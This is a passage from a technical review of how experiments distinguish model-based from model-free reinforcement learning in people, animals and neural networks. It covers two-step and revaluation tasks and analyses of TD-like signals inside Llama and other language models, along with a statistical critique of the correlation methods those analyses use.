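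The researchers then fitted a hybrid learner that runs both algorithms and takes a weighted average of their values. The median weight on the model-based values was 39%. In a comparison that let different people use different algorithms, the hybrid best described an estimated 48% of the population, followed by pure TD learning at 18%.

More surprisingly, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that receives dopamine and is usually associated with model-free prediction errors, also reflected model-based values. For each participant, they computed the TD error based on model-free values and the difference between that error and one based on model-based values. If the region carried only a model-free error, the difference signal should have explained none of the activity that the model-free error left unexplained. It explained some on both sides of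 the brain, and in the right ventral striatum its weight was larger in people whose choices were more model-based (r² = 0.28 across participants).

In a second analysis, activity at the start of each trial, which should reflect the value of the coming choice, showed an effect of the previous reward but no reliable interaction with the transition for the group as a whole (p > 0.4). The interaction again varied with how model-based each person's choices were. With 17 people, these correlations are suggestive at best. The scanner measures blood oxygen rather than dopamine, so the model-based part of the signal may come from something other than dopamine.

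Even with those reservations, the result weakens the case for treating a TD error as the mark of a model-free learner. A model-based system can in principle compute TD errors, and here a brain region known for such errors seemed to compute them partly from model-based values. Daw and colleagues point out that a model-based learner doesn't need these errors to learn transitions, and suggest that the brain might use them to train a model-free system, which would memorise a planner's recommendations and carry them out later without planning. Such a system would be hard to classify from its choices.

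### Revaluation tests

The two-step task can't distinguish a model-based learner from one that uses the successor representation (SR). Since the transitions are fixed, an SR learner soon expects 0.7 visits to pink and 0.3 to blue after option 1, the same numbers a model-based learner uses. When the rewards drift, both learners recompute the same values. The experimenter has to change the transitions to tell them apart.

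Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, did this with people. In their first experiment, participants watched two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward, and learned which starting image led to the larger reward. In a relearning phase, every sequence began at its middle image. In some games, the rewards at the two ends swapped places. In others, the rewards stayed put, but each middle image now led to the other sequence's final image. Either change made the other starting image the better one. Participants then said which starting image they preferred, without having seen either one since the change.

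A second experiment used choices between rooms in a castle and added a condition called policy revaluation. In this condition, a large new reward changed which action was best in a middle room. The connections between rooms stayed the same, but anyone who started at the beginning should now expect to end up somewhere else. The table gives the predictions for learners that don't use replay, along with the human results.

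| Change, experienced only from the middle onward | Model-free | SR | Model-based | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards change | Keeps old preference | Changes preference | Changes preference | Largest shift |
| Transitions change | Keeps old preference | Keeps old preference | Changes preference | Smaller shift, but clearly above the no-change condition |
| A new reward changes the best later action | Keeps old preference | Keeps old preference | Changes preference | About the same as for changed transitions |

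None of the three pure learners matches the human column. A mixture of SR and model-based values does, and Momennejad and colleagues prefer that explanation. But a pure SR learner could not produce most of the adjustment people made after a transition change. Among the 58 people in the first experiment, the difference between changed transitions and no change was about three times as large, relative to its variability, as the difference between changed rewards and changed transitions (t = 9.05 against 2.89).

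A model-based learner that picks up new transitions more slowly than new rewards would show the same gap. The policy condition tested this explanation, because the only new information in it was about rewards. Such a learner should have handled it as well as ordinary reward changes, but people handled it less well.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a task of this kind and simulated the handicapped learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. It also checked a weak point of the policy condition. Some participants will have often tried the path that becomes best after the change during the original learning, which might help them later. The researchers therefore compared each person's results with how often that person had chosen the worst path during the original learning.

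### A recurrent network that behaves like a planner

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave a version of the two-step task to a recurrent network. At each step, the network received the current observation, its last action and its last reward, and produced an action and an estimate of the state's value. A model-free algorithm adjusted the network's weights over many episodes, and the researchers then froze the weights for the test.

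The frozen network chose like a model-based learner, tending to switch after a rare transition and a reward. The researchers also regressed its TD errors on those of a model-based and a model-free reference learner. The model-based errors accounted for 89% of the variance and the model-free errors for practically none. This comparison used 30 episodes of 100 trials each from one of eight trained networks.

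This result is a good example of the earlier point that a network needn't apply its training rule to its input, but it is weaker evidence about what the network computes. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick calculated the TD errors from the network's value output, using the same formula as the training algorithm. They didn't find the errors among the network's units. The result therefore shows that the value estimates reflected the structure of the task, but not how the network arrived at them.

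In this version of the task, each second-stage state had a single reward probability, p in one state and 1 − p in the other, and p changed from time to time. Because one state was good when the other was bad, a learner had other ways to look model-based.

### How model-free learners imitate model-based choices

Planning barely increases reward in the original task, which gives experimenters a reason to modify it. Akam and colleagues tuned simulated learners to maximise reward, and the model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the model-based one on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds that planning brings no advantage in the original task. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a reduced task with common transitions on 80% of trials and no choice at the second stage. One second-stage state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities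 swap every 50 trials. In this task, the model-based learner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free one on 59.4%.

The reduced task also made the purely model-free learner look model-based. Its choices showed a strong interaction between reward and transition, although its updates never used the transition. The interaction comes from the learner's preferences before the trial began. When it picks the better option, 80% of its trials end in either a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, compared with 20% when it picks the worse option. It picks the better option mostly when it already strongly prefers it, so it is likely to repeat the choice whatever happens on the trial. The regression wrongly attributes this repetition to the trial's reward and transition.

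Adding a predictor for whether the previous choice was the better one removed the false effect. It also reduced the genuine effect in a model-based learner by about a third, so experiments that use this predictor may need more data. When rewards drift, the predictor has to reflect how much better or worse the chosen option was, because a yes-or-no predictor leaves some of the false effect.

A cleaner remedy is possible with networks but not with people. The experimenter can give a network the same history twice, changing only the last event, for example from a common to a rare transition. The network starts both versions of the trial with the same preferences, so any difference in its next choice must come from the change.

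**Richer states.** A model-free learner can also genuinely produce the interaction if it divides the task into different states from those the experimenter had in mind. Akam and colleagues simulated a learner that distinguishes four situations at the first-stage choice, depending on where the last trial ended and whether it was rewarded. It learns a separate value for each option in each situation by ordinary model-free updates, without representing where either option leads. After the good state has swapped many times, it learns that option 1 is best after a reward in pink and option 2 after a reward in blue. It therefore switches options when a rare transition to blue is rewarded, as a planner would.

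Because this learner remembers only one trial, a regression that includes events from several trials back can distinguish it from a model-based learner. Only the last trial influences its choices, while the influence of past events on a model-based learner fades gradually over trials. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick ran such an analysis over five trials, and their network's choices resembled those of rats whose pattern of choices ruled out this simple learner.

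**Replay.** A model-free learner that stores past transitions can also pass revaluation tests. Suppose a start state has a value of 0, and the value of the next state has just risen to 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, replaying the stored transition three times raises the start state's value to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The learner gets close to the right value without visiting the start state again. In the two-step task, replaying old trials with option 2 passes most of blue's new value back to option 2, since most of those trials went to blue. Enough replay gives the same values as calculating them from the transition counts, as the earlier algebra showed.

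Replay takes time, so experimenters can limit it by shortening the gap between the change and the test, or by filling that gap with another task. Momennejad and colleagues gave people up to 20 seconds for the final answer, and people answered more slowly after transition changes than after reward changes. The researchers took this delay as a hint of model-based computation, but replay just before the answer would cause a similar delay, and they accept that replay could explain some of the behaviour.

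### Inferring a hidden state

A more capable imitator assumes that the world is always in one of two conditions, pink good or blue good, and infers which. In the reduced task, a learner that starts with even odds and sees a reward in pink should raise the odds of "pink good" to 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If the next trial ends in blue without a reward, the odds rise to 16 to 1. Akam and colleagues' version also allows for a small chance that the condition has switched. The learner then follows a fixed rule, choosing option 1 if pink is probably good and option 2 otherwise.

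This learner is neither model-free nor model-based by the definitions used here, because it doesn't correct the values of options with TD errors or estimate which state each option leads to. It does have some information about how the environment works. Akam and colleagues describe its hidden state as a form of world model, though not one that predicts the next state from an action.

Looking several trials back doesn't distinguish this learner from a planner, because the influence of past events on its choices fades gradually, as it does for a planner. Akam and colleagues could separate the two only by fitting both algorithms to the choices and comparing the fits. Their simulations had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each learner, while a participant in Daw and colleagues' experiment completed about 200 trials. Akam and colleagues also doubt that this strategy explains most of the human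 results, since people would need long experience to discover the regularity, but that reason for doubt doesn't apply to a network trained on very large numbers of episodes.

The recurrent network could have learned the hidden-state strategy, and there is some evidence that such networks learn strategies of this kind. In another of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick's simulations, either the left or the right target gave reward, and the rewarded target switched from time to time. The network's activity clustered according to which target was currently rewarded, and after a reversal on one target, the network's value estimate for the other also changed. A network that did the same in the two-step task could easily have produced the published choices and errors.

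The most promising remedy is to change the transitions as well as the rewards, so that option 1 sometimes becomes the usual way to blue. The learner then can't infer from a reward in pink alone which option to choose. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used occasional reversals that turned common transitions into rare ones. When transitions and rewards change independently, researchers who record activity can also distinguish predictions of the next state from predictions of reward. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a variant in which an explicit cue signals each reversal, so the learner doesn't have to detect it.

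Reversals make the imitation harder but not impossible. A learner could track four conditions, one for each combination of which state is rewarded and which option leads to it, and have a fixed response to each. That may be too much for an animal to discover, but perhaps not for a network trained on thousands of reversals. A stronger test would train the network with fixed transitions and introduce the first reversal only after freezing its weights. A network that adapted would have to be learning the new transitions, or at least the new consequences of its choices, from its input. However, a network could fail this test and still be planning, using transition probabilities stored in its weights.

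### When planning looks model-free

A model-based learner can also look model-free. Akam and colleagues simulated a model-based learner that keeps updating its transition probabilities. When it gave too much weight to the latest transition, the effect of reward on its next choice became larger than the interaction between reward and transition type, so it would have looked mostly model-free in a standard analysis. This happens because, after a rare transition from option 1 to blue, the learner starts to believe that option 1 leads to blue, so a reward there is a reason to choose option 1 again.

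A person who has misunderstood the task might reason in much the same way, so instructions matter. Daw and colleagues told participants that the transition probabilities would stay fixed and that each option led mainly to one of the states, but not which one. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that more detailed instructions made people's choices mostly model-based. The well-known mixture of strategies may therefore partly reflect confusion about the rules. Researchers can reduce the risk of misreading such confusion by explaining the task fully and by including model-based learners with mistaken beliefs among the algorithms they fit.

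A planner that uses action sequences, the subject of *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, could also be mistaken for a model-free learner. It might treat "option 1, then the left-hand button" as a single unit and repeat the whole unit after a win. It would then repeat its first-stage choice after a reward regardless of the transition, as a model-free learner does. One test is whether the agent also repeats its second action when it reaches a different second-stage state.

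### Giving the tests to language models

Language models can do these tasks in text. *CogBench* (2024), a collection of psychology experiments adapted for language models, included the two-step task, but the models it tested are now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Demircan and colleagues used a simplified two-step task to look for learning signals inside Llama. Most of the problems with human and animal experiments also apply to language models, and a few are worse.

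If the prompt states that option 1 usually leads to pink, the language model can use that sentence instead of learning the transitions from experience. A model-based pattern would then show that it can use transition knowledge, but not that it acquired that knowledge from experience. Leaving the sentence out makes the test fairer but may confuse the model, as poor instructions may confuse people. Running the test with several wordings would at least show how much the results depend on the prompt.

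A language model's training data may also include descriptions of the task. Many papers building on Daw and colleagues' experiment describe what a model-based learner does after a rare transition, so the model could simply repeat this standard answer. Changing the cover story helps a little, but reversing the transitions unannounced is better because the standard answer is then wrong.

Revaluation tests are harder to interpret when the whole history stays in the prompt. A person in the relearning phase has to remember the starting images, while a transformer can attend to them directly. Even a transformer that makes temporal-difference (TD) updates in its layers could pass both the reward test and the transition test, so passing them is weak evidence that a network is model-based.

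Failure could be more informative than success. Suppose a language model reports the new values of the middle states correctly but keeps its old preference between the starting states. It has learned about the change, so it is most likely using values stored at earlier tokens. If it adjusts to changed rewards but not to changed transitions, stored predictions of which states will be visited are a good candidate explanation. Without the questions about the middle states, the old preference might only mean that the model missed the change. Momennejad and colleagues asked their participants similar questions during relearning.

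Experimenters can usually read the probability of each answer directly from a language model's output, instead of estimating it from hundreds of choices. This makes it practical to compare many pairs of histories that differ in one event, and to fit competing algorithms far more precisely than is possible with 200 trials from one person.

### What choices leave undetermined

More data can't settle everything, because some learners with different insides make exactly the same choices. The reduced two-step task gives a simple example. Let p be the probability of a common transition, and let V(pink) and V(blue) be running averages of the rewards received in each state. For a model-based learner, the difference in value between the two options is

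Q(option 1) − Q(option 2) = (2p − 1) [V(pink) − V(blue)]

Researchers usually assume that the probability of choosing option 1 depends on this difference multiplied by a number β, which measures how consistently the learner picks the better option. They can therefore infer only the product β(2p − 1) from choices. A learner that believes p is 0.7 and has a β of 5 gets a product of 2, as does a learner that believes p is 0.9 and has a β of 2.5. The two learners choose each option with the same probability after every possible history, although their transition matrices are different.

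A learner with no transition matrix can match both of them. It keeps the same two running averages, multiplies their difference by 2 and uses the result as its tendency to choose option 1. Model-free training could set that multiplier in a network's weights, since the multiplier works well as long as the transitions stay fixed. No experiment with fixed transitions can distinguish this rule from planning, however many trials it has.

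The planner predicts how much reward each option will bring, so it can compute a TD error when the second-stage state appears. The fixed rule has only a tendency to choose and doesn't predict reward, so it has no such error to compute. A researcher could therefore find a difference in the learners' internal representations that doesn't show in their choices.

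## Correlating internal features with two kinds of surprise

Researchers compare the step-by-step errors of several reference learners with the activity inside a network or a person's brain, to look for differences that don't appear in choices.

### The precedent in brain imaging

In Gläscher and colleagues' brain-imaging experiment, participants trained extensively on the transitions of a task with two successive choices before learning what the outcomes were worth. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, this design was inspired by Tolman and Honzik's work on latent learning, in which rats that had wandered through a maze without food found their way quickly once food appeared. After the training, a model-free learner would have no basis for choosing, because none of its actions had ever led to a reward. Anyone who chose well straight away must have combined the known transitions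 with the new information about rewards. Participants' choices did look model-based at first, but this pattern faded quickly.

The reward-free phase also separates the two error signals. Without rewards, all values are zero, so the reward prediction error is zero at every step, while the state prediction error starts high and falls as the person learns. Once rewards begin, both errors vary, and researchers can include them in a single analysis to estimate how much of a region's activity each explains after accounting for the other.

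*The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* links state prediction errors to the lateral prefrontal cortex, the intraparietal sulcus and the anterior cingulate, and reward prediction errors to the striatum and nearby regions. A later imaging study of 28 people, *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, found state prediction errors in the insula and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain, and reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum. The division between prefrontal and striatal regions therefore seems fairly robust, though the exact regions vary.

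This division does not separate the two kinds of learning cleanly, however. As described earlier, Daw and colleagues found model-based values in the ventral striatum's signal. Dopamine, the chemical most closely linked to reward errors, also seems to signal errors about events themselves. *Multiple associative structures created by reinforcement and incidental statistical learning mechanisms* cites evidence that errors in dopamine-related regions reflect deviations in an outcome's identity as well as its value. If an animal expects one flavour and gets another that it likes just as much, the value error is zero, but such a region could still respond. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* reviews similar evidence that these errors can reflect state-specific associations. Such a signal resembles the TD error of the successor representation (SR), an error with an entry for every state and no term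 for reward.

### Running the analysis on Llama

Demircan and colleagues applied the approach to Llama 3 70B. They wrote three tasks as text and recorded the residual stream after each of the model's 80 layers. They recorded it once per step, always at the same word or punctuation mark, so that differences between words would not affect the comparison.

For each block and each task, they then trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the recorded vectors. The SAEs had 16,384 latents for two of the tasks and 8,192 for the third, but only a few dozen latents in a block varied. The researchers correlated these latents with every signal from the reference learners and kept the highest correlation for each signal in each block. If one learner's signal had a higher top correlation than another's, they took this as evidence that Llama's computation was more like that learner's. Each signal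 is therefore matched to its own best latent, whereas in the brain-imaging analysis the two errors compete to explain the same activity.

| | Two-step task | Grid world | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the sequence | Llama's own choices | Q-learning agents | A random walk |
| Transitions | Deterministic | Deterministic | Random |
| Runs | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Where activity was recorded | "pick" | "go" | The comma after each state |
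| TD errors averaged over | Last 4 transitions | All past transitions | All past transitions |
| Main rivals to TD learning | Learner that ignores future rewards | The same, plus a learner given random rewards | Learner that counts transitions |

Demircan and colleagues averaged the TD error over several past transitions, instead of using only the latest one, because a transformer can attend to many earlier events at once. For the two-step task they used a window of four, so an isolated error of 8 would show up as roughly 2 on each of four successive steps. They chose this window because it fitted both Llama's behaviour and its internal activity well. The 0.58 correlation reported below for that task therefore comes from a TD signal that they had already partly tuned to the activity.

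### The two-step task

This task is a simplified version of the one designed by Daw and colleagues. Llama chooses left or right and sees either an apple or an orange, then chooses left or right again and receives points. A given option always leads to the same place. Every run had 30 episodes, and choices in the first seven were random so that Llama would see enough of the environment. Llama often learned the best sequence of choices, while the smaller Llama 8B stayed around chance.

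Demircan and colleagues fitted three reference learners to Llama's choices and scored each by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the learner gives higher probabilities to the choices Llama made. Q-learning scored 2,729. A "myopic" learner, which considers only the immediate reward, scored 2,864. A learner that repeats whatever it has often done before scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing. Q-learning fit reliably better than the myopic learner in a paired test across runs (t = −3.40, p = 0.001).

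The first choice never earns any points, so a myopic learner that starts with equal values for both options always gives each a 50% chance. At the second choice, its values match a Q-learner's because the episode ends straight afterwards. Q-learning's advantage must therefore come almost entirely from the first choices, and it shows that Llama took later rewards into account when making them. The advantage is modest, at 1.35 nats per run, which is about the total log loss of two coin-flip guesses.

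Demircan and colleagues did not fit a model-based learner to Llama's behaviour, though such a learner also takes later rewards into account. In this environment, it would need to try each first option only once to know where it leads. The behavioural comparison therefore rules out a learner with no foresight but does not show whether Llama's foresight comes from TD learning or from planning.

For the internal analysis, the researchers added two variants of the task, one in which the rewards changed halfway through and one in which the transitions changed. The closest match to the TD error was a latent in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, which means the TD error accounts for about a third of the latent's variance. Like the TD error, this latent jumped when an unexpected reward or state appeared. Other latents followed the Q-values or the immediate rewards.

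This task did not include a comparison with state surprise, but the changed rewards provide an informal one. When only the rewards change, every transition is still the expected one, so state surprise should stay near zero while the TD error jumps. A latent that also jumps can't be tracking state surprise alone. But it could be tracking how improbable the score was, since an unexpected score in a text prompt is also an unexpected token. A planner that computes TD errors from its model would also show jumps at the same moments as a TD learner.

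### The grid world and a reviewer's objection

In the second task, Llama read records of Q-learning agents moving around a 5 × 5 grid and had to predict each agent's next action. The agents always started in the same square and received −1 for every move except the one that reached the goal, which earned +1. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 agents and analysed the first 320 observations of each.

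Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, but it could have done this by learning which actions the agent usually took. To test whether rewards mattered, the researchers kept the actions and replaced the rewards with random ones, which made Llama's predictions worse. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agents were still exploring and a small difference later. Swapping plus and minus signs had an even smaller effect, perhaps because the one unusual number still marked the goal. Llama was therefore using the rewards, but probably got much of its accuracy from the actions alone.

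The network's latents correlated best with the Q-values of the agent that had produced the record, ahead of two controls, the myopic values and the values of a Q-learner trained on random rewards. The same agent's TD errors also had the highest correlations in most blocks, and some latents from block 40 onward correlated with them at 0.75 or more. The myopic errors correlated highly as well. These comparisons show that the latents reflect the actual rewards and something about future ones. But neither control is a model-based learner, and a model-based learner would eventually have much the same Q-values as the agent.

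A reviewer proposed a simpler explanation, that Llama might just be repeating the actions from the best episode so far. For the published version, Demircan and colleagues modelled this as a "look-up" learner, which favours an action in a state if that action was taken there in the highest-scoring episode. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices in the two-step task better. In the original grid, however, the look-up learner's predictions were very similar to Llama's, because the agents soon settled into a fixed route from a fixed start.

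The researchers therefore moved to a 7 × 7 grid with a new random start in every episode. The look-up learner stayed around chance, while Llama learned to predict the actions. On squares that agents had visited before, but only on routes from other starting points, the look-up learner also performed at chance, while Llama's action probabilities were much higher and matched those of the Q-learning agent. SAE latents also correlated better with Q-values than with look-up values, and the difference was greater in the larger grid.

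This is a good answer to the reviewer, because copying one successful route fails from a new starting point. But it doesn't settle the question of planning, because a learner with a map of the grid could also find the goal from anywhere, probably after fewer episodes. The two reward tasks are also of little use for studying state surprise. Their transitions are deterministic, so a learner that counts transitions has almost no state surprise once it has tried each move.

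### A graph without rewards

The third task has random transitions and no rewards, and provides the direct comparison between TD error and state surprise. Demircan and colleagues built a graph of 15 states in three communities of five. Each state has four neighbours. In each community, three states connect only to other members, and the other two are bottlenecks that each connect to a different community. A random walk moves to one of the four neighbours with equal probability at every step.

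Llama's input was only a comma-separated list of state names, such as "cake" or "horse". Each of the 20 runs had 401 observations and newly drawn names. After about 100 transitions, Llama was close to the best possible accuracy of 25%, and it averaged 24.3%. The researchers recorded its activity at each comma. At the comma after "horse", the input includes the move to "horse" but not the next move, so the activity there could include both an error about the latest move and a prediction of the next one.

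One reference learner built an SR with TD updates (discount 0.99, learning rate 0.05), and the other counted transitions. At each step, each produced 15 numbers, one per state.

Ordinary state surprise would be useless in this graph. Once a learner knows the transitions, every move has a probability of 1/4 and a surprise of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so there is no variation to correlate with anything. Demircan and colleagues instead gave surprise one entry for each state x:

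surprise(sₜ, x) = −ln T(sₜ, x) if x is the state that came next

surprise(sₜ, x) = −ln [1 − T(sₜ, x)] if it is not

With the transitions fully learned, the state that comes next gets 1.39. The three other neighbours that could have come next each get −ln 0.75 = 0.29, and the remaining 11 states get 0. So the vector shows which state occurred and which others were possible, even though its total is the same at every step.

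The first surprises in a run depend on the learner's starting counts, and Demircan and colleagues don't describe how they set those counts. With 60 possible moves and only 400 transitions per run, these counts could affect a noticeable share of the data.

For each state, the researchers took its series of values from these vectors and found the SAE latent that correlated best with it, so different states could match different latents. They then averaged these best correlations across states. The table shows the highest averages in any block.

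| | SR learned by TD | Transition counting |
|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error signal | 0.60 (TD error) | 0.18 (state surprise) |

The SR had higher correlations throughout the network, and the correlations peaked in late blocks. Demircan and colleagues conclude that Llama represents the graph like an SR and learns it by TD updates. Zeroing the latent that best matched the TD error also lowered Llama's accuracy. A later section discusses this intervention.

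### What the SR and the transition matrix look like here

The gap between 0.62 and 0.49 is easier to interpret with the values in the tables. T contains only 1/4 and 0. In a fully learned SR, a walk that starts from an ordinary member of a community is expected to visit its starting state 8.6 times, each other member 7.6 to 7.8 times, and each state outside the community about 6 times. The SR therefore mostly records which community the walk is in, while T records exact neighbours.

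Suppose a latent shows only whether the walk is in one community. Its correlation with a fully learned SR's values for the states in that community would average about 0.94, compared with 0.73 for T. A network that represented the communities clearly would therefore match the SR more closely than it matched T, no matter how it had learned the communities, even by counting.

The SR learner in the experiment may not have converged, however. If its table started at zero and received one TD update per observation, each row would total only about 1.3 expected visits by the end of a run, instead of the eventual 100, and would mostly describe the current state and its immediate neighbours. Replaying earlier transitions at every step could bring the table much closer to its final form, and the averaging suggests that Demircan and colleagues did something like this. Their 0.62 therefore depends on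 how much replay the SR learner had, as well as on Llama.

### Why state surprise scored so low

The correlation of 0.18 for state surprise is puzzlingly low. A latent that only recognises the word "horse" when it has just appeared would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the state-surprise entry for the horse once the transitions are learned, because that entry is highest exactly when the horse comes next. Llama needs the current word to predict its neighbours, so this information should be somewhere in the network at the comma.

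One likely explanation is that the SAEs did not keep it in a usable form. Twenty runs with 15 names each use up to 300 different words, but only a few dozen latents varied, too few to have one for every word. A low correlation would then reflect the limits of the SAEs more than what Llama represents. Another possibility is that the surprise at each move was compared with activity from one step earlier, before Llama had read where the walk went.

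The averaging also makes this a comparison between a slow signal and a fast one, as well as between TD learning and counting. The SR's TD error subtracts the row for the old state and adds 0.99 times the row for the new one. The row that one transition adds is almost the same as the row that the next subtracts, so most of the terms cancel when we average over a whole walk. While the SR is still far from fully learned, the average for each state, taken literally, is mostly the share of the walk spent there so far. A single visit at step 200 changes this share by at most half a percentage point. The formula for surprise has no such averaging, and its entries can change completely from one step to the next.

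### Checking the result without the autoencoders

Demircan and colleagues repeated the comparison with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't need SAEs or a search for the best latent. CKA measures whether steps that are similar in one system are also similar in the other. Suppose Llama's activity at step 40 resembles its activity at step 90 but not at step 60. CKA is high if a reference learner's table rows or errors show the same pattern of similarity across all pairs of steps.

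In the calculation, X contains Llama's activity and Y the learner's values. Each has one row for every step, and each column has its mean subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is between 0 and 1. If X and Y each have a single column, it is the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 gives a CKA of 0.36.

As before, the SR was more similar to Llama's activity than the transition matrix was, and its TD errors were more similar than surprise was. This makes it less likely that the SAEs alone produced the result, and it removes the advantage a signal might get from having many latents to choose from. But the check used the same reference learners and signals, including the averaged TD error, so it does not address the difference in speed between the two error signals. CKA also gives the most weight to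 the directions in which activity varies most, which may have little to do with the task.

### Other language models

The main correlations are the same in the October 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025. In the preprint, Demircan and colleagues suggested repeating the work on other language models, and by the published version they had run most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both models did worse than Llama on the two-step task, and the reference learners predicted their choices less accurately than Llama's, but the correlations with internal latents were similar. In the grid world, both models had latents that matched TD values and errors better than the alternatives. Both also reproduced the SR's advantage in the graph task.

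The result is therefore not peculiar to one network. However, the same researchers used the same tasks and reference learners, so any bias in the comparison would carry over to the new networks. The two-step correlations also hardly changed when performance dropped. If the TD-like latents made Llama good at the task, we might expect a weaker network to have weaker ones. Perhaps these networks compute the errors but use them poorly, or perhaps the latents respond to something in the text that has little to do with choosing well.

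### Prediction errors during reasoning

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar signal in language models solving mathematics problems. A correct final answer counts as a reward of 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the value of an unfinished solution is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly.

They estimated this chance from rollouts, by letting the model finish the same partial solution several times and counting the correct answers. If 2 out of 10 attempts succeed before a certain paragraph and 7 out of 10 succeed after it, the paragraph has raised the estimated chance from 0.2 to 0.7. Its TD error is then about +0.5, because the discount is almost exactly 1 and there is no reward until the end. A paragraph with a mistake would typically have a negative error.

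Xu and colleagues averaged the network's activity over each paragraph and trained a small probe to predict the error from it. They call the coordinates of the residual stream that the probe relies on most "dopamine neurons", and those that predict the chance of success itself "value neurons". They say the names describe an analogy in function, not a biological correspondence. One such coordinate in layer 5 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose sharply when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a mistake. The probe is a clear improvement on an earlier version of the work, which picked 50 coordinates per layer by looking for patterns like these in selected cases.

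Rollout estimates are noisy. With ten attempts, an estimated chance of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates is noisier still. Xu and colleagues evaluated the probe only on errors larger than 0.3 in either direction. Averaged over the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors was 0.152 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.267 with 0.2, 0.281 with 0.3 and 0.193 with 0.4. The average correlation is modest but positive at all four thresholds, and it is highest at the one they chose.

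A few coordinates also seem to be enough to predict the errors about as well as the whole vector. Xu and colleagues removed up to 99% of the trained probe's inputs, smallest weights first, without retraining it. The correlation stayed about the same over most of this range. The other coordinates may still carry the information, since a probe that already predicts well from a few inputs gains little from using more.

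Using the probe to select reasoning steps improved accuracy. At each paragraph, a model wrote four candidate continuations and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy over three models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a candidate at random and 67.3% for asking the model to rate its own candidates. Two methods that score the text by how probable its tokens were gave 64.2% and 66.2%, so token surprise was a worse guide to good steps than the predicted TD error. However, Xu and colleagues did not test whether token surprise could explain the activity of the "dopamine neurons" themselves.

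Value-related coordinates in a Qwen model overlapped far more than chance with those in two versions of it that had further reinforcement learning. For the most important 1% of coordinates, the overlap with each version was about 0.28, measured as shared coordinates divided by all coordinates in either set, against 0.005 for random selections. Later reinforcement learning therefore did not create these coordinates from scratch. This fits the evidence from Llama that networks can have value-like signals without training on rewards. Xu and colleagues also found value neurons in Llama, Phi and Gemma models, and mention an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson.

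These experiments do not test how a network learns, because the models receive no feedback on their earlier answers and the experiments do not check whether a prediction error changes later predictions. A model that recognises a good step will become more likely to succeed, and its internal estimate may rise accordingly without any learning rule. An experimenter could test learning by putting a series of attempts and their outcomes in the prompt, then checking whether the activity after each outcome predicts how the network's estimates change on the next similar problem.

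## What a better correlation does not establish

In the graph task, Llama's best-matching latents had an average correlation of 0.60 with the TD error of the successor representation (SR) and 0.18 with state surprise. Demircan and colleagues took this gap as evidence that Llama learns the graph by TD updates. But much of the gap could come from the search for matching latents and from how the researchers prepared the two signals. Even if the TD error correlated better in a fair comparison, some model-based learners could still explain the result.

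### How large a chance correlation can be

A latent that has nothing to do with a signal will still correlate with it slightly. Over n independent steps, such correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.05 for the 401 steps of one run. But Demircan and colleagues kept only the best latent for each state, and the best of many chance correlations can be well above zero. The largest of 8,192 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 50 is 2.25 above it. Dividing by √n gives the best correlation to expect when no latent is related to the signal. (Only in the top right cell does the division overshoot, giving 0.54, because correlations can't exceed 1.)

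| | 401 effective steps | 50 effective steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 independent latents | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 50 independent latents | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The SAE had 8,192 latents, but only a few dozen varied, so the second row is more realistic. The right-hand column matters because successive steps are not independent when both the latent and the signal change slowly. Suppose that from one step to the next a latent keeps a fraction a of its deviation from its mean, and the signal keeps a fraction b. A standard approximation for the number of effective steps is then

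n × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

With a and b both at 0.88, a run of 401 steps has about as much information as 50 independent ones.

Averaging over 15 states and 20 runs does not remove this effect, because the average of 300 inflated maxima is still inflated. The effect would be smaller if the researchers had chosen each latent using all the runs together, but their description suggests that they searched each run separately.

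These figures are only illustrative, and they don't refute the 0.60 result, which is higher than anything in the table. But the 0.18 for surprise is so close to the chance level that it may reflect no relationship, and some of the 0.60 may be due to chance too.

Although the same search was run for both signals, chance would have helped them equally only if they changed at the same speed. The formula contains the product ab, so slow latents inflate the correlation with a slow signal much more than with a fast one. For example, with 50 latents and a at 0.9, the expected best correlation with an unrelated signal is 0.15 if b is 0.3 and 0.45 if b is 0.98. The averaged TD error is slow and surprise is much faster, so the search could have favoured the TD error considerably.

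CKA, which also favoured the SR and its error, avoids this search, but its chance level is still not zero. For unrelated random data with p and q dimensions, it is roughly

√(pq / [(n + p)(n + q)])

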